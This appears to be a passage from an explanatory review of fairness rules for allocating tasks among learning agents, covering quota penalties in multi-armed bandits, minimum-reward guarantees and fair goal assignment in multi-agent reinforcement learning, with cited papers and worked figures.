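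Fang and colleagues' learning algorithm adds a penalty to an agent's estimated reward whenever that agent is behind its quota. If the penalty exceeds the lost reward by a clear margin, the expected shortfall at the end stays below a constant, however long the job is. But their bound on the largest expected shortfall during the job grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks. They recommend penalties when some quotas matter more than others, such as for a company that wants a healthy market share but can't afford to invest in every product.

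### What an allocation rule requires

A quota requires something that can be counted and assigned, and an allocator with the authority to assign it. In *Achieving Fairness in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, an earlier version of their paper, Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019) give the examples of an access point that allocates time slots to wireless transmitters and a planner who distributes small jobs among online workers.

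Robots that choose their own tasks in a ward have no such planner. They could still follow a rota if they shared a clock and knew which slots were theirs, but they would have to agree on who uses the free slots. As with a shield, the rule equalises the work done only if the agents carry out the tasks they are assigned.

The number of tasks can also hide differences in effort, since three long tasks are more work than three short ones. The rule could count minutes instead, but that requires a rough estimate of how long each task will take before assigning it.

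Guaranteeing a minimum reward is harder still. Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness*, study choices that affect everyone at once, such as which programme a television channel should show. The channel promises each group of viewers a fraction of the highest average enjoyment that group could get. It can't keep every possible set of promises. For example, if one group likes only the first of two programmes and another likes only the second, the channel can't give both groups more than half of their maximum. It can always keep its promises if the fractions add up to at most 1.

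Even then, the channel has to learn what viewers like, so some early shortfalls are unavoidable. Manupriya and colleagues prove that in the worst case the total shortfall over T rounds grows at least in proportion to √T, and their algorithm guarantees that it grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds, the lower bound is 100 and the upper bound is 1,000, ignoring constants. A quota on tasks avoids this problem because the program always knows how many tasks each agent has received.

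An allocation rule must also still apply after training. In *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024) trained agents to travel to separate goals, which a central rule assigned during training. The rule minimises the longest distance any agent has to travel. For two agents, it would choose distances of 4 and 4 over 1 and 6, even though the total is 8 instead of 7. The agents also received a reward for travelling similar distances.

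After training, the agents choose their own goals from what they observe nearby. On average, they were 21% fairer and 7% less efficient than agents trained with the most efficient assignments. Aloor and colleagues measure fairness as the average distance divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation started at half the average, a 21% improvement would raise Jain's index from 0.80 to about 0.85. This is a good result for a modest loss of efficiency, but nothing in the deployed system enforces the assignment, so the policy needs the same testing as any other trained policy.
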